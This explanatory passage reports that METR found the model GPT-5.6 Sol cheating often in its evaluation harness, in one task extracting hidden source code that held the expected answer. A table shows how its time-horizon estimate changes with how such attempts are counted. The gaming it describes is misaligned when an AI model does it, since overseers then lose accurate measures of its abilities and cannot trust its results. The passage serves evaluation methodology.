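Even a careful review may not give a clear answer. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts:

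| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model gets no credit for work it did not do. But a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly, which would make the recorded failure a false negative. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both mistakes, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. To find out whether the model could do those tasks, an evaluator would have to fix the flaws the model exploited and rerun the tasks.
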